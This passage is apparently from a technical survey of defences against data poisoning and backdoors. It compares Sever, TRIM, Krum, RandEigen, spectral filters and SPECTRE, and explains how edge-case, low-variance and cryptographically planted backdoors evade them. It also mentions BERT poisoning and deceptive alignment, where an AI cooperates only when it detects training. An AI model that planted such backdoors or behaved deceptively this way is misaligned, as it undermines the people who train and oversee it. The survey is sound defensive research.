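With the hinge loss, an example's gradient is exactly zero once the model classifies it correctly by a wide enough margin. This is why Sever missed some poisoned emails in the spam experiment by Diakonikolas and colleagues until it had removed others. Repeated filtering works there because the model is convex. An email with zero gradient has no influence on the fitted spam filter. It can do harm only if the boundary moves, and then its gradient is no longer zero. A large neural network lacks this protection because it has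 many solutions. If the network has fully learned a backdoor, deleting the poisoned examples leaves the current parameters at a critical point, with the backdoor still in place. Only further training or retraining from scratch could remove it.

None of this violates Sever's theorem, which guarantees only that the honest gradients average nearly zero. Fitted poison adds almost nothing to the average gradient, so when that average is near zero, the honest gradients' average is too.

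A filter that runs at every training step, as in the robust gradient descent of Prasad and colleagues, is applied to the poison while its loss is still high. Diakonikolas and colleagues considered this design but chose to filter only after each complete fit, because a round of filtering takes more computation than a gradient step and they found that few rounds removed anything. Their choice makes sense for a bound on the clean gradient, which depends only on the final parameters, but the earlier steps matter more against a backdoor.

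A single poisoned example also stands out more in a small batch than in the full dataset. In a batch of 128, one gradient with an offset of G adds about G²/128 to the variance, which exceeds Sever's threshold of 12σ² once G is above about 39σ. In a dataset of 100,000, the offset would need to be about 1,100σ. However, when a model has far more parameters than the batch has examples, clean gradients also spread widely in some directions by chance, so a practical filter needs a higher threshold, which cancels part of the advantage.

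### Sever against subpopulation attacks

Jagielski and colleagues tested Sever on a model that classifies faces by gender. They took 7,000 training images and 6,054 test images from UTKFace, a collection of labelled face photographs, and retrained only the last layer of a pretrained image network. As in their CIFAR-10 experiment, they formed 100 clusters and added mislabelled images from one cluster at a time. The number of images they added was half, equal to or twice the number of training images in the cluster. The most vulnerable clusters had around 40 to 60 images, so even the largest attacks on them added images equal to between 1% and 2% of the training set.

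Jagielski and colleagues compared Sever with TRIM, a defence that fits the model, drops the examples with the highest loss and repeats. They ran both defences for up to five rounds. To show each at its best, they gave it the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know.

The table shows target damage at the largest budget, in percentage points, for four of the clusters that suffered most without a defence.

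| Cluster | No defence | TRIM | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

Sever roughly halved the average damage, from 33 points to 18, but about one in six members of each cluster was still misclassified because of the attack. TRIM reduced the average to 12 points but was much less consistent, removing the damage completely in one cluster and slightly increasing it in another.

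At the middle budget, the average damage was 19 points without a defence, 14 with TRIM and 9 with Sever. At the smallest budget, it was 13 points without a defence, 2 with TRIM and 5 with Sever, although neither defence helped the second cluster.

These averages probably overstate how well both defences work. Jagielski and colleagues picked the clusters that did worst when the model was trained without a defence. Each cluster has at most a few dozen test images, so chance contributes to the damage figures, and some of the worst clusters would do better after any retraining. For the same reason, differences of a few points between TRIM and Sever mean little.

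The attack was hard to notice because it did little damage outside the target cluster. With no defence and as many poisoned images as cluster members, this collateral damage averaged 0.3 points over the five worst-hit clusters. For Sever and TRIM, Jagielski and colleagues report only damage to the target, so the comparison does not show how many errors the defences themselves caused elsewhere.

A filter can make a poisoning attack more effective. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with a small synthetic dataset of three groups of 20 points each, adding 30 poisoned points to one group. The poisoned points outnumbered the honest ones in that group, so logistic regression learned the wrong label for it. The honest points then had the highest loss, so TRIM removed them, and the refitted model was even more wrong about the group. Sever gave similar results.

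This may explain TRIM's uneven record on the faces. If the first fit matches the honest images, the poison has a high loss and TRIM removes it, but if the first fit matches the poison, TRIM removes honest images instead. Both the loss and the gradient depend on how well the current model fits an example, and poison that makes up the majority of a local group can change the model's predictions for that group.

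TRIM did little to stop attacks on text classifiers. Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they trained the whole model, the worst attack caused 51 points of target damage, and TRIM reduced the damage by only about 8%. When they trained only the final layers, TRIM did not reduce the damage.

They also tried two filters designed for backdoors, which look for anomalies in the network's internal representations instead of its gradients. Activation clustering splits the training examples of each class into clusters and discards a suspicious one. On UTKFace it found every poisoned image, but it removed 25.7% of the training set, including many honest images. Target damage fell only from 22 points to 19, and the error on other images rose by 3.8 points. Spectral signatures, which scores each representation along the direction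 of greatest variation, found 45% of the poison, and target damage rose to 29 points. On the film reviews it removed 15% of the data and found 13.3% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would find.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Researchers have tested robust averaging mostly in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some clients, which train it further on their own data and return the changes in the parameters, called updates. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model. A malicious client can poison its own data, and it can also send the server an arbitrary update.

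Robust aggregation replaces the plain average of client updates. For each parameter, the *trimmed mean* discards the highest and lowest client values and averages the rest. *Krum* keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and *multi-Krum* averages several such updates. *Norm clipping* shrinks any update above a certain length.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) was an influential early test of these rules. It introduced *edge-case backdoors*, which target natural inputs that are rare in the clean data. In one experiment, the attacker wanted an image classifier to label aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines livery as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains many aeroplanes but none of Southwest's. In another experiment, the attacker wanted the model to read sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones.

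Like the rare word in the spam filter, rare inputs help the attacker because few honest examples counteract the poisoned ones. When Wang and colleagues gave half of the rare examples, correctly labeled, to honest clients, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. It weakened further when honest clients held 90% of them.

The attacker took part in one round out of ten. On the aeroplane task, attackers who could only change their training data got past norm clipping and a rule based on the geometric median, but Krum and multi-Krum mostly stopped them. On a sentiment task, they also got past multi-Krum. Attackers who controlled the update itself succeeded against all of these rules. Krum sometimes helped them, because when it selects the malicious update, no honest update is included in that round to dilute the backdoor.

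Wang and colleagues also prove that the change in weights can be small. Suppose that changes of size s to m rare inputs would be enough to make a network give the attacker's answers. Then a change to the weights of one layer can produce those answers on the unmodified inputs, while leaving the network's output on every clean example the same. The size of the weight change is at most

s√m/ρ,

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations. The proof requires the activations of all the examples, clean and rare, to be linearly independent, which is another form of spare capacity. When ρ is not too small, a limit on the size of updates therefore leaves room for a backdoor.

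The rules that did reject the attack also disadvantaged honest clients with unusual data. When ten honest clients also held correctly labelled Southwest aeroplanes, Krum never selected any of their updates. Adding noise to the averaged model also weakened the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and even more on Southwest aeroplanes.

### Recent tests disagree

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built the *BackFed* benchmark to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions, after finding that earlier papers used different numbers of attackers, different data and sometimes faulty code. In their main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, and the server picks ten clients at random each round. Malicious clients poison 20 of every 64 training examples. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, and the attack success rate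 is the average over the last 30.

Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, tested a system that detects intrusions in oilfield computer networks. They used public network data to simulate ten sites. Two were malicious and tried to make any attack traffic that carried a trigger pass as normal. They ran the 30-round training with ten random seeds.

The table compares success rates (%) for attacks that use a fixed trigger pattern. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters in which each client holds a different writer's characters.

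| Method | Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Dao and colleagues, FEMNIST | Aljumaily and colleagues, intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 65.2 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 85.6 | 5.4 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 0.2 | – |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | – | 40.1 |
| Limit on update size | 48.9 | 66.9 | 100 |
| Filter using a clean reference | – | – | 100 |

The trimmed mean almost eliminated the backdoor in the intrusion detector, but on both datasets in *BackFed* it did worse than no defence. Multi-Krum's 40.1% covers ten runs with different seeds. The backdoor succeeded completely in five runs and almost never in the other five, so a developer who trained only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Multi-Krum's 12.2% on CIFAR-10 is optimistic because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round.

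Aljumaily and colleagues designed the filter in the last row. The servers compute a reference update from a small set of clean data and accept a site's update if it is not too long and does not point too far away from the reference. This worked very well against an availability attack, in which the malicious sites sent reversed and enlarged updates. The detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over all classes of traffic, was 0.091 with plain averaging and 0.696 with the filter, compared with 0.708 without an attack. Under the backdoor attack, the score was 0.693, but every triggered intrusion got through. The malicious updates were small and pointed in nearly the same direction as the reference, so the filter accepted them.

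Attacks with enlarged updates were easier to stop. When the malicious sites tripled their backdoor updates, clipping accepted updates to the length of the reference cut the success rate to 4.8%, compared with 99.3% for the ordinary backdoor under the same clipping. *BackFed* shows the same pattern. When all the malicious clients attacked in a single round with greatly enlarged updates, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.4% with a plain average, 0.8% with the trimmed mean and zero with norm clipping. With Krum it was still 75.8%, because the enlarged updates lay close to one another and far from the honest ones.

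The trimmed mean failed against many small pushes on CIFAR-10 and succeeded against one large push, which fits the idea that it limits conspicuous outliers. Its success on the intrusion detector needs another explanation, which may be the size of the models. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) calls the trimmed mean a weak aggregator because the bound on its error grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The intrusion detector has 2,319 parameters and the CIFAR-10 network about 11 million, so the bound is roughly 70 times looser for the larger network.

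The tests differ in other ways. Aljumaily and colleagues discarded the three highest and three lowest of every ten values, more than enough to remove both attackers' values whenever they were extreme. Their attack also ran while the honest sites were still making large changes to the model. In *BackFed* the model had already converged, so honest updates may have opposed the backdoor less. Neither experiment isolates the effect of each difference.

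*BackFed* includes stronger attacks that optimise the trigger as well as the poison. One of them, IBA, succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 against six of the seven robust rules and 60.8% of the time against the seventh. Dao and colleagues conclude that existing defences can't reliably stop such attacks, but poisoning explains only part of this result, because the optimised trigger could already fool the model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had trained on it. One detector in the benchmark caught 99.3% of the malicious updates, and the success rate was still 100%. An aggregation rule controls what the model learns from its clients, so it can't prevent a pattern from fooling a model trained only on clean data.

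Dao and colleagues also tested edge-case backdoors, and no common rule reliably stopped them on both datasets. The attack success rate with Krum was 32.5% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on FEMNIST. With a rule that reverses the update for parameters on which clients disagree, the rates were 2.8% and 0%, respectively. But the CIFAR-10 rate under this rule reached 100% in at least one round, so the result depends on when training stops.

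### The best evidence for robust averaging

Lee and colleagues report much better results with RandEigen. Like Sever, it looks for the direction in which gradients vary most and removes outliers along it, but it does this at every training step, on the gradients or updates that the server is about to average. Exact versions of such filters are too slow for large models, so RandEigen first randomly projects each gradient onto far fewer dimensions, which roughly preserves the distances between gradients. It then filters in rounds until the greatest variance stops changing or it reaches a limit on rounds or removals.

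RandEigen's running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data. With about 9,000 parameters, it was more than 300 times as fast as an earlier filter. It also doesn't need an estimate of how much honest gradients vary, which Sever's threshold requires.

In the federated tests, a fifth of the clients were malicious. Two backdoor attacks on small image classifiers succeeded between 20% and 35% of the time without a defence, and between 3% and 14% with RandEigen. RandEigen reduced the success rate of a stronger backdoor, in a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, from 100% to 6.6%. Accuracy without an attack fell by at most two percentage points.

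Two older filters did about as well as RandEigen against these backdoors. RandEigen's clearest advantage was against HiDRA, an availability attack designed to defeat such filters. On handwritten digits, accuracy under this attack was 93.4% with RandEigen and about 10% with the older filters, which is no better than guessing.

The most relevant results come from ordinary training on a single dataset, again of handwritten digits. RandEigen cut the success rate of gradient matching from 87.0% to 4.2%, and that of a subpopulation attack from 93.0% to 3.1%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. Lee and colleagues also plotted the gradients at the first training step, and those of the poisoned examples were clearly separated from those of the clean ones. This supports filtering before the model fits the poison.

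The 3.1% is not directly comparable with the 17 or 18 points of damage that remained when Jagielski and colleagues used Sever, because digits are much easier to classify than faces and the two tests measure success differently. Nobody has run both filters on the same attack, so the contribution of timing is unknown.

### What the bound implies about backdoors

The theorem behind RandEigen does not explain these results. Let σ² be the largest variance of the honest gradients in any direction, and let ε, the corrupted fraction, be at most 1/12. Lee and colleagues prove that the average of the remaining gradients differs from the honest average by at most

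√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ

in expectation. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, which is why they call it near-optimal. But the constant is very large. At ε = 1/12, where it is smallest, the bound is 116σ. For a twelfth of the gradients to shift the average that far, each would need an offset of about 1,400σ. The constant also grows as ε shrinks, whereas Sever's bound of order σ√ε gets tighter.

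Even a much tighter bound would not rule out a backdoor, because small errors can add up over many steps. Suppose the attacker can shift the average gradient along one weight by b at every step. Let a be the weight's distance from its best value on clean data, η the step size and ξ the curvature of the clean loss in that direction. Each step of gradient descent then gives

a_new = a − η(ξa − b).

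If ξ is positive, honest gradients pull the weight back more strongly the further it moves, and it settles at a = b/ξ. If ξ is zero, as for a word that never appears in honest email, nothing pulls the weight back, so after T steps it has moved by ηTb.

Suppose the gradient error at each step is b = 0.01, the learning rate is η = 0.1, and training runs for 10,000 steps. The weight moves by only 0.01 if the curvature is 1, but by 10 if the curvature is zero. For the word that appears in one input out of 10,000, the curvature is 0.0001 and the weight moves by about 9.5. That is nearly a thousand times as far as the same error moves a weight in a common direction, where it is harmless. With poisoned data, the error shrinks as the model fits the poison, but by then the model has learned the backdoor.

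Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks might bias each step only a little and still reach their goal, and they leave such attacks to future work. They also cite Drupe, an attack whose poisoned examples have internal representations statistically similar to those of clean examples. They note that this kind of defence would not stop an attack that could do the same with gradients.

The evidence that RandEigen stops backdoors is experimental and covers only the attacks that Lee and colleagues tried. The poisoned gradients in those attacks were outliers. Only one attack was designed to beat filters. It tried to reduce the model's overall accuracy, and it was designed to exploit the fixed thresholds of older filters instead of RandEigen's stopping rule. The tests did not include edge-case backdoors or the optimised triggers from *BackFed*.

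They also used much larger budgets than an attacker may need. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. If documents are similar in length and each batch contains 1,000 of them, about one batch in 600 includes a poisoned document. A filter would have to recognise that document by its gradient among 999 clean ones.

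## Can poisoned examples be told apart from unusual honest ones?

Besides gradients, a filter can examine the features that a network learns, and a defender can examine the finished model. Each method works only if poison differs from honest data in a particular way, and attackers can often avoid that difference.

### Filters on learned features

Each layer of a trained classifier turns the input into a new list of numbers. The list from one of the last layers is the input's *representation*. Tran, Li and Mądry argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) that training amplifies a trigger in these representations, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label.

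Their filter handles one label at a time. Like Sever, it scores each example by its squared distance from the average along the direction of greatest variation, but it uses representations instead of gradients. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples, removing 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrains from scratch.

Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with one label, Δ the distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations, and σ² a limit on the variance within either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the groups if

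Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Some cut-off then has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones below it. As with gradients, poison with a large enough offset dominates the variance, so the direction of greatest variance must be nearly parallel to the line between the clean and poisoned averages.

If ε is 1%, the gap Δ must be about 24σ. Poison at that distance shifts the overall average by εΔ, or about 2.4σ√ε, which is the same order as the shift Sever tolerates in gradients. The proof therefore covers only poison that moves an average noticeably. The condition is no weaker for representations, but they help because triggers stand out more in them.

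In practice, the filter can work even when the condition fails. Tran and colleagues added up to 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to the 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images of one label. If two of their attacks each used 500 poisoned images, their measurements imply gaps of about 4σ and 6σ, less than the roughly 8σ the condition requires. With 500 poisoned images, the filter left at most seven in their main network's training data. After retraining, the network gave triggered images the attacker's label about as often as a clean model did. With 250 poisoned images, up to 57 remained, but retraining still removed the backdoor.

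Tran and colleagues also tried robust training methods from the same family as Sever and report, without giving figures, that these could not reliably detect the poison.

### Poison in a low-variance direction

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that a backdoor can use enough poisoned images to work but too few for the spectral filter to catch. On CIFAR-10, 125 images, each with one altered pixel, produced a backdoor that succeeded 63% of the time. With between 64 and 256 poisoned images, the filter deleted clean images instead, and the backdoor succeeded more often than with no defence. The filter worked when there were 512 or more poisoned images.

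Clean representations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 in the widest direction and 0.5 in the direction that separates the poison, and that 2% of the examples are poisoned, with an offset of 5. The poison raises the variance in that direction from 0.25 to about 0.75, but the filter still ignores it because the variance in the widest direction is 100.

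SPECTRE first rescales the data so that clean representations have a variance of 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, the offset becomes 10 standard deviations and the variance in the poison's direction rises to about 3, so that direction now stands out. The scale must come from a robust estimate of the clean data's covariance, because whitening with the whole corrupted dataset's covariance would set the variance to 1 in the poison's direction too.

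Attackers can also spread the signal over several directions. In an *m-way* attack, each group of poisoned images carries a different altered pixel, and the attacker uses all the pixels together at test time. SPECTRE's score therefore combines many directions, giving more weight to those with the most variance after whitening. In a test with two pixels and 250 poisoned images, filtering with this score left 30 of them, compared with 97 when the score used only the top direction.

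Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, proved the first guarantee for this kind of filter. They assume that clean and poisoned representations each follow a bell curve, and that the poison is less spread out than the clean data. Let ρ be the gap between the averages after whitening, and ξ, which is below 1, the poison's largest variance on the same scale. If

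ρ ≥ c√(log(1/ε) + ξ),

the filter reduces the poisoned share from ε to the order of εᵐ, where m can be any whole number and the constant c depends on m. At ε = 0.1%, the square root is at most 2.8, whereas Tran and colleagues' condition requires a gap of 77σ. The value of c is unknown, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the new requirement barely grows as the poison gets rarer.

This requires a strong assumption about the data and a very large sample. Hayase and colleagues cite a requirement of order d²/ε² examples just to estimate the covariance of d-dimensional representations. With their 4,096 dimensions and ε = 5%, that is almost seven billion examples, and they had about 5,000 per label. They therefore keep only a few dimensions before estimating anything. The filter's success depends on how many they keep, and keeping 60 can make it fail completely.

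Even a successful filter usually misses some poison, which accumulates over long training runs. Wang and colleagues call this *backdoor leakage*. When 15% of the clients in a federated system for handwritten characters were malicious, the backdoor eventually succeeded 99% of the time despite the SPECTRE filter. They reduced the success rate to 0.7% by training a second model from scratch on the filtered data, stopping its training early, and using it to check any input that the main model gave the attacker's label. Early stopping alone works only when poison is rare. The model learned its main task before the backdoor when 3% of clients were malicious, but it learned the backdoor first when 25% were.

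Some attacks leave almost no detectable difference between poisoned and honest examples. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral filter flagged 135 images in a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, it caught none of the poisoned images, even though the researchers had specified which class to search. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested spectral signatures and SPECTRE on small synthetic datasets that stand in for larger ones. Spectral signatures failed, and SPECTRE worked on some datasets but not on CIFAR-10. Researchers still use spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied them to models of computer code, where all the attacks could reach a 100% success rate with 1% poisoned data.

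### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no filter can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. Suppose a training set contains several hundred photographs of cats in hats and few other hats. An attacker may have pasted the hats in, or the photographers may have liked cats in hats. The files could be the same in both cases. A filter's decision depends only on the files, so it must delete the photographs in both cases or keep them in both.

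Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet without changing any labels. Adding a hat to other images then pushed the model towards predicting "cat". Features that nobody planted can work the same way. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

A filter that deletes the hats may also delete a rare breed of dog, which, like a trigger, appears as a distinctive feature in a few examples with one label. Losing the hats may seem harmless in either case, since a hat should not decide what animal is in a picture, but without examples of the breed the model may no longer recognise it. Krum's rejection of honest clients with Southwest aeroplanes was a mistake of this kind.

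The argument does not show that every trigger looks natural. A white square in the same corner of 500 photographs is suspicious only to someone who knows what photographs usually look like. Existing defences rely on this kind of knowledge in the form of assumptions. Spectral filters assume that poisoned examples have unusual representations, and other defences assume that triggers are small or that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean data.

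### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the model's average output on an example with φ when exactly k other examples with φ are in the training set. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. The feature's strength is

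s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such example. They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature shared by the same number of examples, when a fixed fraction of those examples is in the training set.

A working backdoor must be fairly strong at some k. A model trained without the poison rarely gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs, and one trained with all of it usually does, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to single out the weaker backdoor instead.

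The method looks for the strongest feature without knowing in advance what it is. It trains 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. For each example, it then fits a linear formula that predicts the networks' output on that example from which other examples were in the training set. The coefficients form a table showing how much each example helps the model with each other one. Poisoned examples help one another, so they form a block in the table with an unusually high sum. Finding the best block exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the method runs many approximate searches and deletes the examples that appear most often in the results.

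The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that carry the trigger, for four of their eight attacks. Without a trigger, accuracy was about 87%.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 20 | 31 | 20 | 85 |
| Wrong labels, 5% poisoned | 13 | 14 | – | 83 |
| Correct labels, 5% poisoned | 42 | 86 | 51 | 85 |
| Correct labels, 10% poisoned | 52 | 72 | 52 | 85 |

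SPECTRE did far worse here than in the tests by Hayase and colleagues, which used other attacks and another network. The strongest-feature method restored accuracy in all eight cases, but it deleted at least 10% of the data, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poison does not help with clean data, did about as well in seven of the eight cases and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point.

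The method initially failed on the attack in the second row. A model trained on half of the data saw enough poisoned examples to learn the backdoor fully, so adding one more changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead, but they knew which examples were poisoned.

An attacker also does not have to plant the strongest feature. A backdoor that works half the time may be weaker than an honest feature such as a rare breed, in which case the method would delete the honest examples.

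### Filtering is as hard as learning robustly

Manoj and Blum, who used memorization capacity to determine when a backdoor is possible, also ask what a sufficient filter would have to achieve. They define a *robust loss*, which counts a classifier as wrong about an input if any permitted trigger could make it wrong. They then compare two tasks that start from the same corrupted training set:

- *Backdoor filtering* means finding a subset of the data on which minimising the robust loss gives a classifier with a low robust loss on new inputs.
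- *Robust generalisation* means finding such a classifier by any method.

They prove that solving either task also solves the other, though the two may tolerate different amounts of corruption. If at most a third of the data is poisoned, it is enough for a filter to keep nearly all the clean examples and leave a set that some classifier fits with low robust loss. The filter does not need to remove every poisoned example.

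Conversely, a robust learner can be used to build a filter when up to a sixth of the training set is poisoned, provided the learner can tolerate twice the actual share of poison. The intuition is that a robust classifier gives a triggered spam email its true label, "spam", while the poisoned copy in the training set is labeled "not spam". Deleting the examples where the classifier disagrees with the training label removes most of the poison. A robust learning method that avoids filtering therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of telling poisoned examples from honest ones.

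The result assumes that the learner knows which triggers are permitted and knows that none of them changes an input's true label. Khaddaj and colleagues say that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. For example, a learner who knows that adding a hat to a picture of a dog does not make it a picture of a cat can require the classifier to ignore hats. Without knowing which features to ignore, the learner cannot calculate the robust loss. Minimising that loss may also take too much computation, although efficient methods exist for some linear classifiers.

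Under the same assumption, a high robust training loss can reveal an attack. If no classifier fits the training set robustly, some examples must contradict others. In Manoj and Blum's experiments on handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned data.

### Searching the finished model

A defender might instead look for the backdoor in the trained model. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang et al.) proves that this is NP-hard in general, even for a defender who has a function g that gives the correct answers. The proof turns a logical formula into a neural network that differs from g on some input exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A method that could always find hidden differences could therefore solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about such formulas. Unless P = NP, no method can do this for every network in polynomial time, but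 particular networks may be easy to check.

They also show that gradient searches can miss backdoors in very rare regions. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each with an independent random brightness between 0 and 1, and the two functions differ only when the average brightness exceeds ¾. The probability of that is below 10⁻⁴². Everywhere else the difference is flat, so its gradient does not point towards the backdoor. A tester who tried an all-white image would find this backdoor, but a backdoor can be in any corner of the input space.

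### Checking one input at a time

Checking whether one particular input activates a backdoor can be easier than searching for one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
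3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that gives a different answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and must say which.

The attacker may change the function in any way that stays within the limit ε, so poisoning is only one method. The limit acts as an average-loss guarantee, and the game tests whether a defender who can rely on it can also protect a single input.

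It is essential that the attacker choose f before learning x*. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input out of 2ⁿ and 0 on all others, with all inputs equally likely. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, they could pick the f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on another random input, which would remove a backdoor from f instead of adding one. With or without an attack, the defender would then receive a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

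If the attacker must choose f first, f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*, so f* must output 1. A defender who raises the alarm whenever the output is 1 then wins almost every time.

How well a defender can do in general depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs it can label freely. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

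where Θ hides a constant factor. Hanneke and colleagues found the same product of VC dimension and corruption for targeted poisoning, and this proof adapts theirs. If ε is about 1/d or more, the attacker can use d equally likely inputs that the class can label freely and change the label of x* alone. The other labels then reveal nothing about the correct answer for x*.

If ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can use other inputs to predict the answer for the suspicious one. They label about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function they received. This sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* disagree. A learning algorithm trained on the sample then predicts the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the function's own answer.

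The proof bounds the failure rate by about 15dε. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1.5%. For d = 1,000,000, the same bound requires ε = 10⁻⁹, and a developer would need billions of test inputs to check such a small disagreement. The result also covers only triggers drawn from the distribution of ordinary inputs, which excludes a word that never appears in honest email.

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class with an efficient learning algorithm, but not for every class. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size circuits has none, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when f* differs from f on a single input. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit scrambled in this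 way, though trained networks may be hard to interpret for other reasons.

For some classes, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are random strings of bits, a leaf at depth k, meaning one reached after k tests, receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. Two trees that disagree on x* also disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, so if ε is tiny, at least one of those leaves must be deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs reach a leaf at depth 20 or beyond. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, without learning anything about the function.

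Christiano and colleagues are interested in such checks partly because they see backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system cooperates only when it detects signs of training. That trigger is not chosen at random, so a defence based on relearning the function may not work against it. They think a defence that inspects how the model computes its answer is more likely to work.

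### When the attacker controls training

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

In one construction, the company adds to the model a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a key can produce. The check treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the answer. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored and original models give different answers. Someone who examines the model's code might still notice the check.

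Another construction withstands even a full inspection of the model and its training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer whose features are random waves. The company trains on unaltered data with the correct algorithm, but draws the waves from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every feature, which flips the answer. Telling these waves apart from properly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Every training example is honest, so data filters have nothing to remove, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that spectral methods cannot find the pattern in the features either.

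An attacker who can only poison data has much less power, because the victim chooses the random numbers and runs the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that spectral filters would probably expose a backdoor planted this way. Those filters have failed against several attacks, which makes this less reassuring. But evading two known filters does not make an attack undetectable in their sense, which requires that every efficient detection method fail.

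They also propose neutralising a backdoor without detecting it, by averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the altered and original inputs get nearly the same answer. The defender needs a limit on the size of that change because an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, and adding more noise to compensate makes the model less accurate on clean inputs.

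## What can any learner promise about a single test input?

Learning theorists have worked out the best any learner can do against an attacker who knows the test input. In their standard model, N training examples and one test input come from the same distribution. The attacker sees all of them and replaces up to b of the training examples. As before, the targeted risk is the share of test inputs that the attacker can make the model get wrong.

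Most results below assume that some classifier in a known class labels every clean input correctly. They also assume that the class is learnable without an attack, meaning that enough clean data brings the error as close to zero as desired.

### Budgets that grow more slowly than the data

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody prove that learning is still possible if the poisoned fraction b/N tends to zero as the dataset grows, for example if b is √N. They give two methods.

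One method is to train on a small random sample of the data. With N = 1,000,000 and b = 100, the learner draws √(N/b) = 100 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 100 × 100/1,000,000, or 1%. As b/N shrinks, the sample grows and this chance falls. If the original learner is *proper* (always outputs a classifier from the class), the new one is too, because only its training data have changed. But the attacker must not know which examples the learner will draw, and the user gets no certificate for any individual prediction.

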